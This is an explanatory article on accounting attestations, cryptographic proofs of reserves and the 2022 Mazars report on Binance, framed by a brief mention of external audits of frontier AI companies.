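# Voluntary third-party attestations: how crypto exchange reserve reports failed, and what that means for AI safety audits

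## What does an attestation promise, and how does it differ from an audit?

An attestation is a report by an outside practitioner, usually an accounting firm, on a claim that somebody else has made. Companies buy attestations because customers and investors who would discount a company's own word may accept it once a licensed outsider has examined the claim. Some attestations give a formal opinion based on extensive testing, while others list the steps taken and the results without giving an opinion. Readers often mistake such a list for a favorable opinion.

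A well-known case involves crypto exchanges, companies through which people buy, sell and usually store digital assets such as bitcoin. The coins are mostly in wallets that the exchange controls, so a customer's balance is in effect a debt that the exchange must pay on request, even if thousands of others ask on the same day. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, rival exchanges hired accounting firms to report on their own reserves.

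Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), now face a similar demand for outside checks. Their claims about how dangerous a model is and whether their safeguards work are harder to measure than an account balance. Six of these companies have agreed, in an accord with the White House, to hire external auditors, so what they have committed to depends on what "auditor" means.

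### The parties and the parts

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules that accountants in many countries follow. Its general standard for assurance on anything other than past financial figures is available in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). Every engagement under it has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users read the report and act on it. A regulator or the users may hire the practitioner, but often the responsible party does, as the Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) points out.

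An engagement also needs a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose a storage company tells its customers that its warehouse held 1,000 crates on the evening of 30 June. The crates are the subject matter, and the figure of 1,000 is the company's claim about them. The criteria are the benchmarks for measuring, such as whether to count an empty crate, one on a lorry at the gate, or one on loan from the warehouse next door. Until somebody settles these, the same figure can be right for one reader and wrong for another. The standard's own example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases over the next three months.

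The practitioner gathers evidence to test the claim. Direct observation is usually more reliable than asking the company, and evidence from outside sources is usually more reliable than evidence from inside the company. The practitioner then gives a conclusion in a written report, whose form depends on the type of engagement.

### Agreed-upon procedures

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner and the client agree on a list of steps, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the result of each. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), this is not an assurance engagement. The practitioner gives no opinion, and readers draw their own conclusions. Two firms that perform the same steps should get equivalent results, so there is little room for judgement and the report's wording is plain. A practitioner may write "compare",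 "inspect" or "recalculate", but should be wary of "we verify" and "we certify", because a reader could mistake them for an opinion.

For the warehouse, the agreed step might be to count the crates at 6 p.m. on 30 June and compare the total with the company's stock list. The report could then end:

> "We counted 1,000 crates in the warehouse at 6 p.m. on 30 June, which agrees with the number on the company's stock list."

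Nobody opened a crate or asked who owned it, because the list of procedures did not include doing so. The practitioner must also state that further procedures might have revealed other matters, and that the firm makes no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate.

A specimen report in the IAASB standard shows how much this leaves to the reader. The practitioner checks 37 purchase contracts against the bidding records and finds one, worth $65,000, that never went out to bid. Management says there was an emergency. For 26 of the 37 contracts, the company paid an amount different from the contract price, which management attributes to a rise in sales tax. The practitioner records both explanations without evaluating them, so the reader has to decide whether to believe them.

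Sources differ somewhat on who chooses the procedures. *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), a warning to investors about crypto reserve reports, says that the company's management determines them. It was written by staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US public companies. The accounting standards instead describe an agreement between the client and the practitioner, and the American rules let the practitioner draft the list. The difference is small in practice, because the client has to accept every procedure and acknowledge that the procedures suit their purpose. The practitioner can refuse the job, and the IAASB forbids a firm to take it if the firm knows that the procedures are inappropriate. One warning sign is a selection meant to bias readers' decisions. This rule protects readers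 only to the extent that the firm can tell what the client has left out.

The rules on who may rely on such a report have loosened. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, named users take responsibility for whether the steps are sufficient, since they know their own needs best, and only they may use the report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the attestation standards for most other US work, had a similar rule but dropped it for reports dated from 15 July 2021. The Journal of Accountancy gives the example of a landlord who wants tenants to have a report on maintenance costs. The practitioner used to have to get the tenants to agree in advance that the steps were sufficient. That agreement is no longer required, and the report can go to the general public.

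This is convenient for landlords, but it removes the only point where a reader had to look at the steps before trusting the result. The IAASB lets the practitioner decide whether to restrict a report, and gives the risk that outsiders will misunderstand it as a reason to do so. The accounting firm Mazars' December 2022 report on the exchange Binance was an agreed-upon procedures report, and it was public.

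### Limited assurance

In a limited assurance engagement, which American accountants call a review, the practitioner chooses the procedures. The client may ask for particular ones, but the practitioner decides what to do, when and how much, and has to do more if something looks wrong. Most of the work is questioning staff and performing analytical procedures, which check whether the figures move as expected. Questions alone are not enough, and the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* reports that the AICPA's proposed new rules reaffirm this.

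In the warehouse, the practitioner might ask the manager how staff keep the stock list, take May's total, add the deliveries and subtract the shipments, and count a single aisle. If the aisle comes up short, the practitioner must keep going until it is clear whether the claim is materially wrong. If nothing turns up, the report could end:

> "On the basis of our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company's figure of 1,000 crates is materially wrong."

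The double negative is deliberate. A statement that nothing came to light is only as reliable as the search behind it, and the search can be thin. Under the standard, limited assurance ranges from just above a level that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same closing sentence can rest on very different amounts of work. For this reason, the practitioner has to summarise the procedures, which readers need to interpret the conclusion, and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

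### Reasonable assurance, and the audit

Reasonable assurance is the high but not absolute confidence that an audit gives. For claims outside the financial statements, American accountants call the engagement an examination. The practitioner has to assess where the claim could be wrong, understand the controls behind the figure and gather enough evidence to bring the risk of a mistaken conclusion down to an acceptably low level. At the warehouse that might mean counting every aisle, opening a sample of crates, reading the storage contracts, writing to customers for confirmation and testing whether the gate log catches everything that leaves. The practitioner can then write a positive opinion:

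> "In our opinion, the company's statement that its warehouse held 1,000 crates on 30 June is fairly stated in all material respects."

Even this opinion is not a guarantee, because the practitioner tests samples and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The opinion also doesn't cover later events. The practitioner has no duty to check anything after the date of the report, and the company could remove the assets the following week.

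The company loses some control over the work. If it locks the back room and the practitioner can find no other way to get the evidence, the practitioner must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the company can propose a list of procedures that leaves out the back room. But the company still chooses which claim to put forward, so an opinion that the warehouse held 1,000 crates can be correct even if the company owes its customers 1,500.

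A financial audit largely closes that gap, because it covers what a company owes as well as what it owns. According to the Journal of Accountancy, an audit provides the same level of assurance as an examination. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the financial statements as a whole are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, and then gives an opinion on them.

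Audits and reserve reports are also supervised differently, according to *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution*, by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Only registered accounting firms may audit public companies, and the PCAOB inspects their work and can discipline them. An unregistered firm, or one with no accountants, may write a report on crypto reserves. Even when a registered firm writes the report, the PCAOB may not have authority over that work.

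The word "attestation" does not help a reader tell these engagements apart. The AICPA uses it for examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures, and so does the GAO's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*, the US government's auditing rules. The IAASB uses "attestation engagement" more narrowly, for assurance on a measurement made by someone other than the practitioner, which excludes agreed-upon procedures. A company that announces an "attestation" has therefore not said whether a practitioner reached a conclusion. To avoid this ambiguity, some proposals for AI audits give each audit an AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

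### Independence, management representations and the expectation gap

An examiner is independent when the examined company has no ties to it, payments to it or powers over it that could bias its judgement or report. The international ethics code for accountants, as summarised in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, calls for independence both of mind and in appearance. An unbiased examiner therefore still falls short if outsiders have good reason to doubt that it is unbiased. The threats listed in the code include self-interest, familiarity, intimidation and self-review, where examiners judge their own earlier work.

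Practitioners must be independent in every assurance engagement. For agreed-upon procedures, the IAASB standard requires them to be objective, but they need not be independent unless a contract or national rule requires it, and the report must disclose whether one does. The AICPA requires independence from the responsible party for agreed-upon procedures too. It wrote most of its detailed independence guidance with financial audits and reviews in mind. Revisions that clarify the rules for other attestations took effect on 15 June 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements*.

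A management representation is a statement by the examined company that the examiner relies on without fully checking it. For example, a warehouse manager might sign a letter stating that none of the crates is on loan from next door. Every examiner relies on some such statements because no one can check everything. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner must ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. An older PCAOB auditing standard treats these letters as part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's own procedures. A refusal to sign is also evidence. The report depends more on the letter when the practitioner does less checking. If the agreed steps are only to count the crates and ask the manager about loans, the manager's word is the only evidence that none of the crates is borrowed.

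The expectation gap is the difference between what an assurance report contains and what its readers believe it contains. It exists even for ordinary audits. The accounting firm Grant Thornton warned the PCAOB that a rewrite of its basic auditing standard could widen the gap between the assurance investors think an audit provides and the assurance it can provide. Readers can more easily overestimate engagements that are more limited than an audit, and companies sometimes encourage them to. SEC staff found that some reserve reports had been presented as equal to audited financial statements, or even as more "precise", which they called a red flag.

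### Voluntary and company-commissioned

US law requires public companies to file audited financial statements every year. They pay their auditors, but they cannot skip a bad year or leave out their debts. With a voluntary attestation, the company decides whether to have a report and picks the examiner, the scope and the date. The storage company could have only its fullest warehouse examined, on the evening after a large delivery.

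In plenty of respectable reporting, the company chooses what the outside firm checks. Among S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance on at least part of it, according to Center for Audit Quality figures in the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*.

Companies had even more discretion over reports on crypto reserves. SEC staff noted that these engagements may have no specific requirements, which leaves the terms entirely to the company. PCAOB staff added that management also decides whether to publish the results, how much of them to publish and in what format. Customers may therefore never learn of unfavorable results.

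## How does a proof of reserves work, and what can it prove?

Bitcoin's blockchain, a public record of every transaction, shows how many coins are at each address, but not who controls the address or how much an exchange owes its customers. In a proof of reserves, an exchange shows that it controls certain coins and, in fuller versions, that those coins match what it owes its customers. Researchers often call the fuller version a proof of solvency.

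### Showing control of the coins

Each address has a private key, a secret number needed to spend the coins there. An exchange can show that it has the key by moving an agreed sum from the address. It can also sign a message with the key, which produces a signature that anyone can check but only someone with the key could have made. An observer then looks up the balances of the addresses and adds them up.

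In 2011 Mt. Gox, then the largest bitcoin exchange, moved 424,242 BTC to an address it had announced in advance (Vitalik Buterin, *Having a safe CEX*, 2022). According to *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015), the transfer exposed the size of the business and the addresses it used, and Mt. Gox never repeated it.

Exchanges keep most customer coins in "cold storage", with the keys on offline computers, so staff have to intervene for every signature. To reduce this work, Buterin suggests that an exchange could reuse a few publicly known addresses, or prove control of a random sample of its addresses. An exchange can't prove what dollars it holds in a bank account this way, so customers have to rely on the bank or an auditor.

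### Adding up what the exchange owes

The simplest proof of liabilities is a public list of every customer and balance. Anyone could add up the balances, and each customer could look for their own entry, but the list would expose everyone's finances. A Merkle sum tree allows much the same checks while disclosing less.

The tree depends on hashes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string called a hash. If one digit of the data changes, so does the hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same hash.

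Suppose an exchange owes Ana 5 BTC, Ben 3, Carla 2 and Dev 10. Each customer has a leaf, an entry at the bottom of the tree. The leaf contains the customer's balance and a hash of their ID combined with a random number. The exchange sends each customer their random number privately. It joins the leaves in pairs, and above each pair it adds an entry containing the sum of the two balances and a hash computed from both entries below. It pairs the new entries in the same way until only one remains. The exchange publishes this last entry, called the root.

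```
                 root: 20
               /          \
             8              12
           /   \          /    \
       Ana 5  Ben 3   Carla 2  Dev 10
```

To check her balance, Ana needs her random number, Ben's leaf (without his name) and the entry containing 12. She recomputes her own leaf, adds 5 and 3, computes the next hash, adds 12 and computes the last one. If her result matches the published root, the total includes her 5 BTC. Even with a million customers, she would need only about 20 entries from the exchange. If the exchange has also proved control of at least 20 BTC, it has enough to cover every balance in the tree.

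Suppose the exchange has lost half its coins and has 10 BTC left. It could omit Dev's account, which lowers the total at the root to 10 BTC. Ana, Ben and Carla would find nothing wrong, because their balances still lead to the published root. Only Dev could notice, if he asked for his proof and the exchange couldn't provide one.

The exchange could instead keep Dev in the tree and add a fake customer with a balance of −10. If it pairs the fake leaf with Dev's, the two cancel out and the root is again 10. Dev receives a neighboring entry of −10 and can reject the proof, but the other customers see no negative number. If the exchange pairs the fake leaf with Carla's, both Carla and Dev see a negative number. Wherever the exchange puts the fake leaf, the customers who can notice it hold at least 10 BTC in total. Buterin concludes that a negative balance gains the exchange nothing over leaving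 customers out.

This holds only if each hash covers both balances below it. In the original design, as Dagher and colleagues draw it, the hash covers only their sum. A dishonest exchange could then tell Carla that her neighbor has 8 BTC and tell Dev that his has none. Both would compute a sum of 10 and the same hash. By doing the same higher up the tree, the exchange could publish a root of 10 and still pass all four customers' checks. Later versions prevent this by hashing each balance separately.

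### How likely is anyone to notice?

Since only the affected customers can detect an omission, the method depends on how many of them check. Suppose that the exchange leaves out m accounts and that each owner checks with probability c, independently of the others. One owner fails to check with probability 1 − c, and all m fail to check with probability (1 − c)^m. The chance that at least one checks, and so catches the omission, is:

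**1 − (1 − c)^m**

| Share of owners who check | 5 accounts omitted | 100 omitted | 1,000 omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

According to Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022), an exchange that omits 69 accounts has a 50% chance of getting caught if only one customer in a hundred checks. Large exchanges have millions of customers, so stealing a little from each of them would seem reckless.

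But the formula depends only on how many accounts are omitted, regardless of their balances. Omitting five accounts of 2,000 BTC each hides as much debt as omitting 10,000 accounts of 1 BTC each, and at a 1% checking rate the exchange would get away with omitting the five about 95% of the time. Dagher and colleagues expect owners of large balances to check more often, since they have more at stake. That probably helps on average, but the exchange can pick a few large accounts whose owners haven't logged in for years.

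The exchange can also see who checks. *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency* (Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues, 2023), a technical review of Binance's system, noted that customers had to download their verification files from Binance's own website. This gives an exchange a record of which customers check, and so which ones it would be dangerous to omit. Jump Crypto describes a more extreme version where the exchange takes a day to answer each request and uses the time to build a new tree that includes whoever asked.

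A customer who finds a balance missing may struggle to convince anyone else. Customers give orders with a password, not a cryptographic signature, so they have no signed record of what the exchange owes them. Some customers will misread the result or forget a recent trade, and people who dislike the exchange may invent complaints. Dagher and colleagues think the problem has no cryptographic solution and probably needs legal regulation.

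Jump Crypto estimated the combined effect of these weaknesses. Its model assumes that 1% of customers check and that the exchange wants a 90% chance of escaping detection. If the exchange cannot predict who will check, and a single complaint is enough to expose it, it can omit only 10 accounts. With near-perfect prediction, it can omit 1,054. If it also takes 50 complaints to expose the exchange, it can omit 411,795. Jump Crypto doesn't claim that the last case is realistic, but the table above is still best read as an upper limit on the protection that customers get from a given checking rate.

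The real share of customers who check their balances may be well below 1%. *LPOR* (Kim, Bator and colleagues, 2026) assumes that between 0.01% and 0.1% check an ordinary Merkle proof, because doing so usually means running a script. It proposes a public table that splits each balance into standard amounts, so that 3.12 BTC becomes three entries of 1, one of 0.1 and two of 0.01. Customers can find their own entries, and anyone can add up the whole table. The paper assumes that this would raise participation to between 0.5% and 5%. The chance of detecting 100 omitted accounts would then rise to between 39% and 99%. All these participation rates are guesses, and even at 5% an exchange that omitted five accounts would usually go undetected.

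An exchange could also send every customer a proof automatically. This would reveal less about which customers check, but Jump Crypto expects it to cause more false alarms. For Binance, Ciattaglia and colleagues recommended that a trusted third party confirm that the tree includes every customer, which brings back the outside examiner that the cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary.

### From Maxwell's tree to zero-knowledge proofs

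Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, first proposed the tree in 2013, according to Princeton CITP's *Provisions*. It let customers check an exchange's liabilities themselves, when previously they had to trust an accountant's total. Mt. Gox went bankrupt the following year with 744,000 BTC missing, a loss that "had gone unnoticed for years", according to a New York Times report quoted in *Xiezhi* (Deng and Clark, 2026). The collapse revived interest in Maxwell's idea (CoinDesk, 2014).

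Exchanges objected that the proof revealed too much. The root discloses the exchange's total liabilities, and Ana learns that some other customer has 3 BTC. *Privacy-Protecting Proof of Reserves without the Moon-Math and without the backup angst* (Todd, 2014) quotes a representative of the exchange Kraken telling customers that a private auditor's report would serve them better. Kraken did let customers check that they were included in the data its auditor saw.

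Provisions, the protocol that Dagher and colleagues published in 2015, was an answer to the privacy objection. The exchange does not publish a balance b, but a commitment to it, g^b · h^r, where g and h are public values and r is a random number that hides b. Multiplying two commitments adds the balances inside them:

**(g^b₁ · h^r₁) × (g^b₂ · h^r₂) = g^(b₁+b₂) · h^(r₁+r₂)**

Anyone can therefore multiply all the commitments together to get a commitment to the total, without learning any individual balance. Each customer privately checks that their own commitment contains the right amount. To rule out negative balances, the exchange uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove a statement without revealing anything else.

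To prove its assets, the exchange takes a large set of addresses from the blockchain, most of which belong to other people. It proves that it has the keys to some of them and commits to the total those addresses contain, without revealing which ones they are. It then proves that its assets equal or exceed its liabilities. Dagher and colleagues estimated that one machine could do all this in a few hours for an exchange with millions of customers.

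If exchanges keep their addresses secret, two of them could count the same coins without anyone noticing. An optional extension has each exchange publish a disguised tag for every key it uses. The same key always produces the same tag, so a shared key shows up on both lists. This works only if the exchanges base their proofs on the same moment in the blockchain, because otherwise they could move the coins to a new address between proofs.

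*Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) reports that several high-profile exchanges implemented even much simpler liability proofs incorrectly. One fault was weak hashing, such as cutting hashes to 8 bytes, which makes it feasible to find two records with the same hash. Another was failing to tie the proof properly to its data or to a public record. If customers cannot be sure that they all have the same root, an exchange can give them different ones. Some systems also did not guarantee unique customer IDs, so two people with 5 BTC each might accept the same leaf as their own, and the exchange would count 5 BTC where it owed 10. Even a sound method therefore tells customers little until somebody has examined the code.

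Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published his essay in November 2022, days after FTX collapsed. He proposed that exchanges use ZK-SNARKs, a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof, to show that the balances add up to the stated total and that none is negative. The method can also handle customers who trade on credit. A customer may owe the exchange bitcoin as long as their other assets cover the debt, and the proof can show that the exchange applied this rule to every account in the tree.

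Binance released a version along these lines in February 2023. Within days, Ciattaglia and colleagues, of the security firm Hacken, found a critical bug. The system handled customers in batches of 864 and carried three figures for each asset from batch to batch, packed into a single number:

**equity × 2^128 + debt × 2^64 + price**

The code did not check that the price was below 2^64. A debt of 2 with a price of 3 therefore gave the same number as a debt of 1 with a price of 2^64 + 3, and an exchange could swap one for the other without detection. It could inflate a coin's price inside one batch to make a fake customer with a single coin appear able to cover almost any debt. Debts that customers owe the exchange reduce the reserves it needs, so fake debts could hide a shortfall. Binance fixed the bug, but nobody could rely on proofs generated before the fix. The review contains no evidence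 that Binance exploited the bug.

OKX, another large exchange, added a related technique, zk-STARKs, in April 2023. As of August 2026, Spark's *Crypto Exchange Proof of Reserves Tracker* (2026) listed Binance and OKX as using zero-knowledge proofs and Kraken as using a Merkle tree without them. The newer systems are mainly faster and easier to check. *PoRv2* (Obici, 2025) describes one that the security firm OtterSec built with the exchange Backpack. The system generated proofs for 750,000 users in eight minutes on a laptop chip, but it still displays a notice that it cannot guarantee the proof includes every user. Customers have to download two files, run a program and compare the balance with their own records for the date of the proof.

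### What no version can prove

Even if every customer checks and the code is perfect, the tree contains only the debts that the exchange put into it. An exchange that holds 20 BTC and owes its customers 20 BTC passes the test, but it is insolvent if it also owes a bank the equivalent of 15 BTC. Jump Crypto gives unpaid salaries as a more ordinary example of an omitted debt. A lender may also have a claim on the coins as collateral for a loan. That pledge need not appear on the blockchain, and the exchange can still sign with the same key.

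A signature also does not show who owns the coins. Todd imagines a firm, LittleBank, that runs short of funds and gets BigBank to sign a message for LittleBank's customer. Customers of both firms see the same coins, and they are unlikely to check with each other. Outsiders can spot the shared coins if exchanges publish their addresses and prove their reserves at the same time, but this does not expose a wealthy friend who signs for only one exchange and does not intend to pay its customers.

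Sole control is just as hard to prove. A key is only information, so an employee, a thief or a business partner may have a copy. Moving all the coins to a single address doesn't prove sole control either, because several parties can share control of one address, as Dagher and colleagues point out. In Todd's view, an exchange can prove at most that it once had access to a key that could spend those coins, though it may have lost the key since.

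Each proof also describes only a single moment. Hackers could empty the exchange the next day, or its owners could disappear with the deposits. More frequent proofs shorten the time in which a loss can stay hidden, and in 2025 Backpack was working towards one every 24 hours. Deng and Clark say the method makes hacks and exit scams harder to cover up but does not prevent them. At Mt. Gox, regular proofs with honest totals would have exposed the missing coins years earlier.

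## Why did exchange reserve attestations lose credit so quickly?

In late 2022, exchanges hired accounting firms to check the list of debts behind a proof of reserves, which cryptography could not do. Mazars, an international accounting firm based in Paris, published the best-known of these reports, on Binance, on 7 December. Nine days later it stopped producing them for all crypto companies. Critics objected to how little the work covered and how Binance described it, though they mostly accepted the arithmetic.

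### The rush to show reserves

FTX was one of the largest crypto exchanges, valued at $32 billion. In early November 2022 a news report raised doubts about its finances and its ties to Alameda Research, a hedge fund that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also founded. As NPR (2022) recounted, Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, then decided to sell his holdings of a token that FTX issued, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. Binance offered to buy FTX but soon backed out. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with at least $8 billion of customers' money missing.

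By 14 November other exchanges were promising to publicly show which coins they held, and some also promised regular reports with third-party audits, according to Axios' *Crypto exchanges volunteer partial audits in trust exercise* (2022). Eric Berman, a crypto regulation specialist at Thomson Reuters, told Fortune (2022) that he doubted Binance would publish its full finances, which private companies are not obliged to do.

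The first disclosures were public dashboards of holdings that Binance, Crypto.com and OKX set up without accountants on Nansen, a blockchain data platform. Customers still withdrew a combined $850 million from Crypto.com and OKX, according to Blockworks' *Crypto Exchange ‘Proof of Reserves’ Not Calming Investor Fears*. The magazine Financial Advisor pointed out that many of these disclosures left out what the exchange owed, lacked review by an outside auditor, and did not show whether the exchange had pledged the coins as collateral for loans.

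### What Mazars did for Binance

Mazars' South African affiliate carried out ten agreed-upon procedures and gave no opinion. Mazars' *Proof of Reserve (“POR”) Report* (2022) covers only bitcoin and "wrapped" bitcoin (tokens on other blockchains that stand for bitcoin), and excludes customers' ether, dollar-backed stablecoins and other tokens. The figures describe holdings only at 23:59:59 UTC on 22 November. Mazars stated that no independence requirements applied to the job.

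To check the assets, Mazars started from a list of 20 addresses that Binance supplied. It looked up the balances itself and found they matched Binance's figures to within 1%. It then checked that Binance controlled each address, using one or more of three tests: having Binance move a set amount at a set time, linking the address to a master key, or looking for a label naming Binance on a public website that tracks the blockchain. For some wallets on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, the label was the only evidence. Mazars conceded in a footnote that these websites add labels on request, after a review that does not cover who holds the private keys.

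The liabilities figure depended more heavily on Binance. Mazars watched Binance's staff run the scripts that extracted customer balances from the company's database. It read the scripts, relying on management to explain their settings, and checked the output's row count and total and looked for duplicate user IDs. It built a Merkle tree from the data so that customers could check whether their own balances were included. These steps would not have revealed a debt that Binance had kept out of the database unless a customer noticed the omission.

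### Why the report has two ratios

Mazars reported two collateralization ratios for Binance, 97% and 101%. Both use the same holdings but differ in how they treat bitcoin that Binance had lent to customers.

| Item | BTC |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin that Binance held | 582,486 |
| Bitcoin that Binance owed customers, before deducting loans | 597,602 |
| Bitcoin that customers had borrowed from Binance | 21,860 |
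| Bitcoin that Binance owed customers, after deducting loans | 575,742 |

The lower ratio ignores the loans, and the higher one subtracts them from what Binance owed:

**582,486 ÷ 597,602 ≈ 97%**

**582,486 ÷ (597,602 − 21,860) ≈ 101%**

Suppose Ana has 10 BTC at an exchange. The exchange lends 2 BTC to Ben, who pledges ether as security and moves the borrowed coins elsewhere. The exchange now has 8 BTC and owes Ana 10, so it is 80% covered. If it subtracts Ben's debt from what it owes, it is 100% covered. Both figures are correct, but if Ana asks for all her bitcoin, the exchange must first get 2 BTC back from Ben or sell his ether to buy bitcoin.

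Binance was in a similar position. It had a surplus of 6,744 BTC if its loans were counted, but without them it was 15,116 BTC short of what it owed, or about $245 million at the time. Whether the surplus was real depended on the tokens that borrowers had pledged as collateral, which were mostly outside the scope of the report. Mazars obtained a list of their dollar values from Binance but published no totals, and none of its ten procedures required it to check the tokens on a blockchain. The 101% figure therefore relied on a comment from Binance's management that its loans were "always over-collateralized".

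Mazars had also agreed to a tolerance that was large relative to the surplus. The asset total came from Binance's own balance reports, and Mazars had to report a mismatch with the blockchain only if it exceeded 1%. One percent of the total is about 5,800 BTC, which is most of the surplus.

None of this shows that Binance was insolvent. A well-secured loan is a real asset, and a lender that has lent out some of its deposits normally has less on hand than it owes. Binance's solvency also depended on its other coins, its cash and its debts to non-customers.

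### How Binance and the press described the report

Zhao tweeted "Audited proof of reserves. Transparency," according to Blockworks' *Binance Shows ‘Proof’ It Has All Your Bitcoin*. ForkLog's *Experts warn of alarming signals in Mazars report on Binance reserves* (2022) summarised a Wall Street Journal interview in which Patrick Hillmann, Binance's chief strategy officer, repeatedly called Mazars' work an audit. Douglas Carmichael, a former chief auditor of the PCAOB, told the newspaper that calling it an audit was a gross distortion.

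Journalists also made the report sound stronger than it was. On the day it came out, The Block's *Binance's bitcoin reserves are collateralized 101% according to Mazars report* (2022) called Mazars a "global auditor" and said it had concluded that the reserves were fully collateralized. Two months later, Fortune (2023) still called the work an audit and said the result meant that Binance's assets exceeded its debt. Mazars had compared only the bitcoin Binance held with the bitcoin it owed customers.

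The report's wording contributed to some of this confusion. Mazars wrote that its purpose was to give customers "additional transparency and reassurance", and one of the agreed steps was to "conclude" whether Binance met the definition of being collateralized. Here "conclude" meant dividing one number by another, but auditors use the same verb to introduce an opinion. Even specialist outlets misreported the figures. Blockworks presented the 575,742 BTC of net liabilities as Binance's assets, and ForkLog did the same with the 597,602 BTC of gross liabilities.

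Some critics focused on what Mazars had not examined. Hal Schroeder, a former member of the board that sets US accounting standards, pointed out that readers learned nothing about Binance's internal controls, or about how well it could sell collateral in a falling market to cover its loans. Mazars had addressed its letter to a Binance company in the British Virgin Islands, and according to ForkLog, Binance's executives could not confirm that this company was the parent or that it controlled the assets. Mazars did look up the balances itself and had Binance move coins from some of the addresses, so the accounting professor who called the report "worthless", according to Fortune, went too far.

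Jesse Powell, a co-founder of the rival exchange Kraken, attacked the 101% ratio. He saw the report as an attempt to prove collateral instead of reserves, and said FTX had used the same trick to appear solvent. Binance replied that the whole gap came from bitcoin loans, and that without them it would be 101% collateralized. Kraken's head of strategy argued in Blockworks' *Are Exchanges Falling Short on Proof of Reserves Efforts?* that exchanges should leave out negative balances, because including them artificially lowers what they owe. Kraken was competing for the same worried customers, but including negative balances did turn a shortfall into a surplus.

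### The accountants leave

The following week, police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried, and Reuters reported on a US criminal investigation of Binance. By Binance's count, customers withdrew $6 billion between Monday 12 and Wednesday 14 December. The exchange suspended withdrawals of one stablecoin, USDC, for about eight hours, which Zhao blamed on a closed bank, but it otherwise met the demand. FTX had failed under similar pressure a month earlier. These withdrawals are better evidence than the Mazars report that Binance could pay its customers, though neither proves that it could have paid all of them.

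Mazars stopped the work on Friday 16 December and gave two explanations that day, according to TIME's *Binance Auditor Mazars Halts All Crypto Work*. An email from the firm cited intense media scrutiny and signs that the reports had not reassured markets. A spokesperson later said that the firm had paused only proof-of-reserves reports, because of "concerns regarding the way these reports are understood by the public". Mazars also told CoinDesk and other outlets that the reports were neither an assurance nor an audit opinion.

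The pause affected Binance, KuCoin and Crypto.com, whose own report had come out only a week earlier. Mazars also removed the Binance report from its website, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Auditing firm cuts ties with crypto clients*. Customers were supposed to use that site to check that the Merkle tree included their balances. Anyone who had trusted the report now had to work out whether Mazars had lost confidence in its findings or only in readers' ability to understand them. Mazars' statements support the second explanation.

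Armanino, a Californian accounting firm that had worked for crypto companies since 2014, was leaving the sector too. It had audited FTX's US business, and FTX customers were already suing it. Its chief operating officer, Chris Carlberg, confirmed the exit in the Financial Times' *FTX US auditor Armanino defends work for failed crypto exchange* (2022). He defended the firm's work but said there was "a pretty big gap in understanding" about what an audit or a proof of reserves provides.

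Armanino's finances help explain why an accounting firm would give up this work. Its digital assets practice brought in less than 1% of its roughly $500 million in annual revenue, so the whole firm was exposed to bad publicity for under $5 million a year. The nine people who produced the reserve reports left to continue the work on their own, and in March 2023 CoinDesk's *Former Accounting Team of FTX US Auditor Armanino Starts 'The Network Firm'* (2023) reported the launch of their company.

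Binance had trouble replacing Mazars. It said that several large firms it had approached, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), were unwilling to do a proof of reserves for a private crypto company, according to The Block's *Mazars to pause all crypto exchange proof-of-reserves reports* (2022). Zhao argued that these firms "don't even know how to audit crypto exchanges".

He had a point, but it was only part of the explanation. The head of the crypto asset manager CoinShares told Bloomberg News, in the story that TIME republished, that his company had to train Deloitte's staff for its 2017 audit, and that Deloitte replaced the team the next year. But Deloitte was already auditing Coinbase, a large exchange listed on the US stock market, so a Big Four firm could audit a crypto exchange if the exchange opened its books and had orderly records.

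### Warnings from two US regulators

On 8 March 2023, PCAOB staff warned investors to exercise "extreme caution" and wrote that proof-of-reserves engagements give the public no meaningful assurance. They did not name Mazars or Binance, but most of their points can be compared with the Binance report.

| Warning from PCAOB staff | The Binance report |
|---|---|
| The work probably does not address what the company owes. | Mazars compared bitcoin held with bitcoin owed to customers, but examined no other debts. |
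| It probably does not address the rights and obligations of the people who hold the assets. | No procedure dealt with customers' legal claims. |
| The company may have borrowed the assets to look better. | No procedure looked for borrowed coins. |
| The company could use or lend the assets after the date of the report. | The figures were two weeks old on publication. |
| Readers get no assurance about internal controls or governance. | Mazars inspected the scripts behind the customer list but did not assess controls. |
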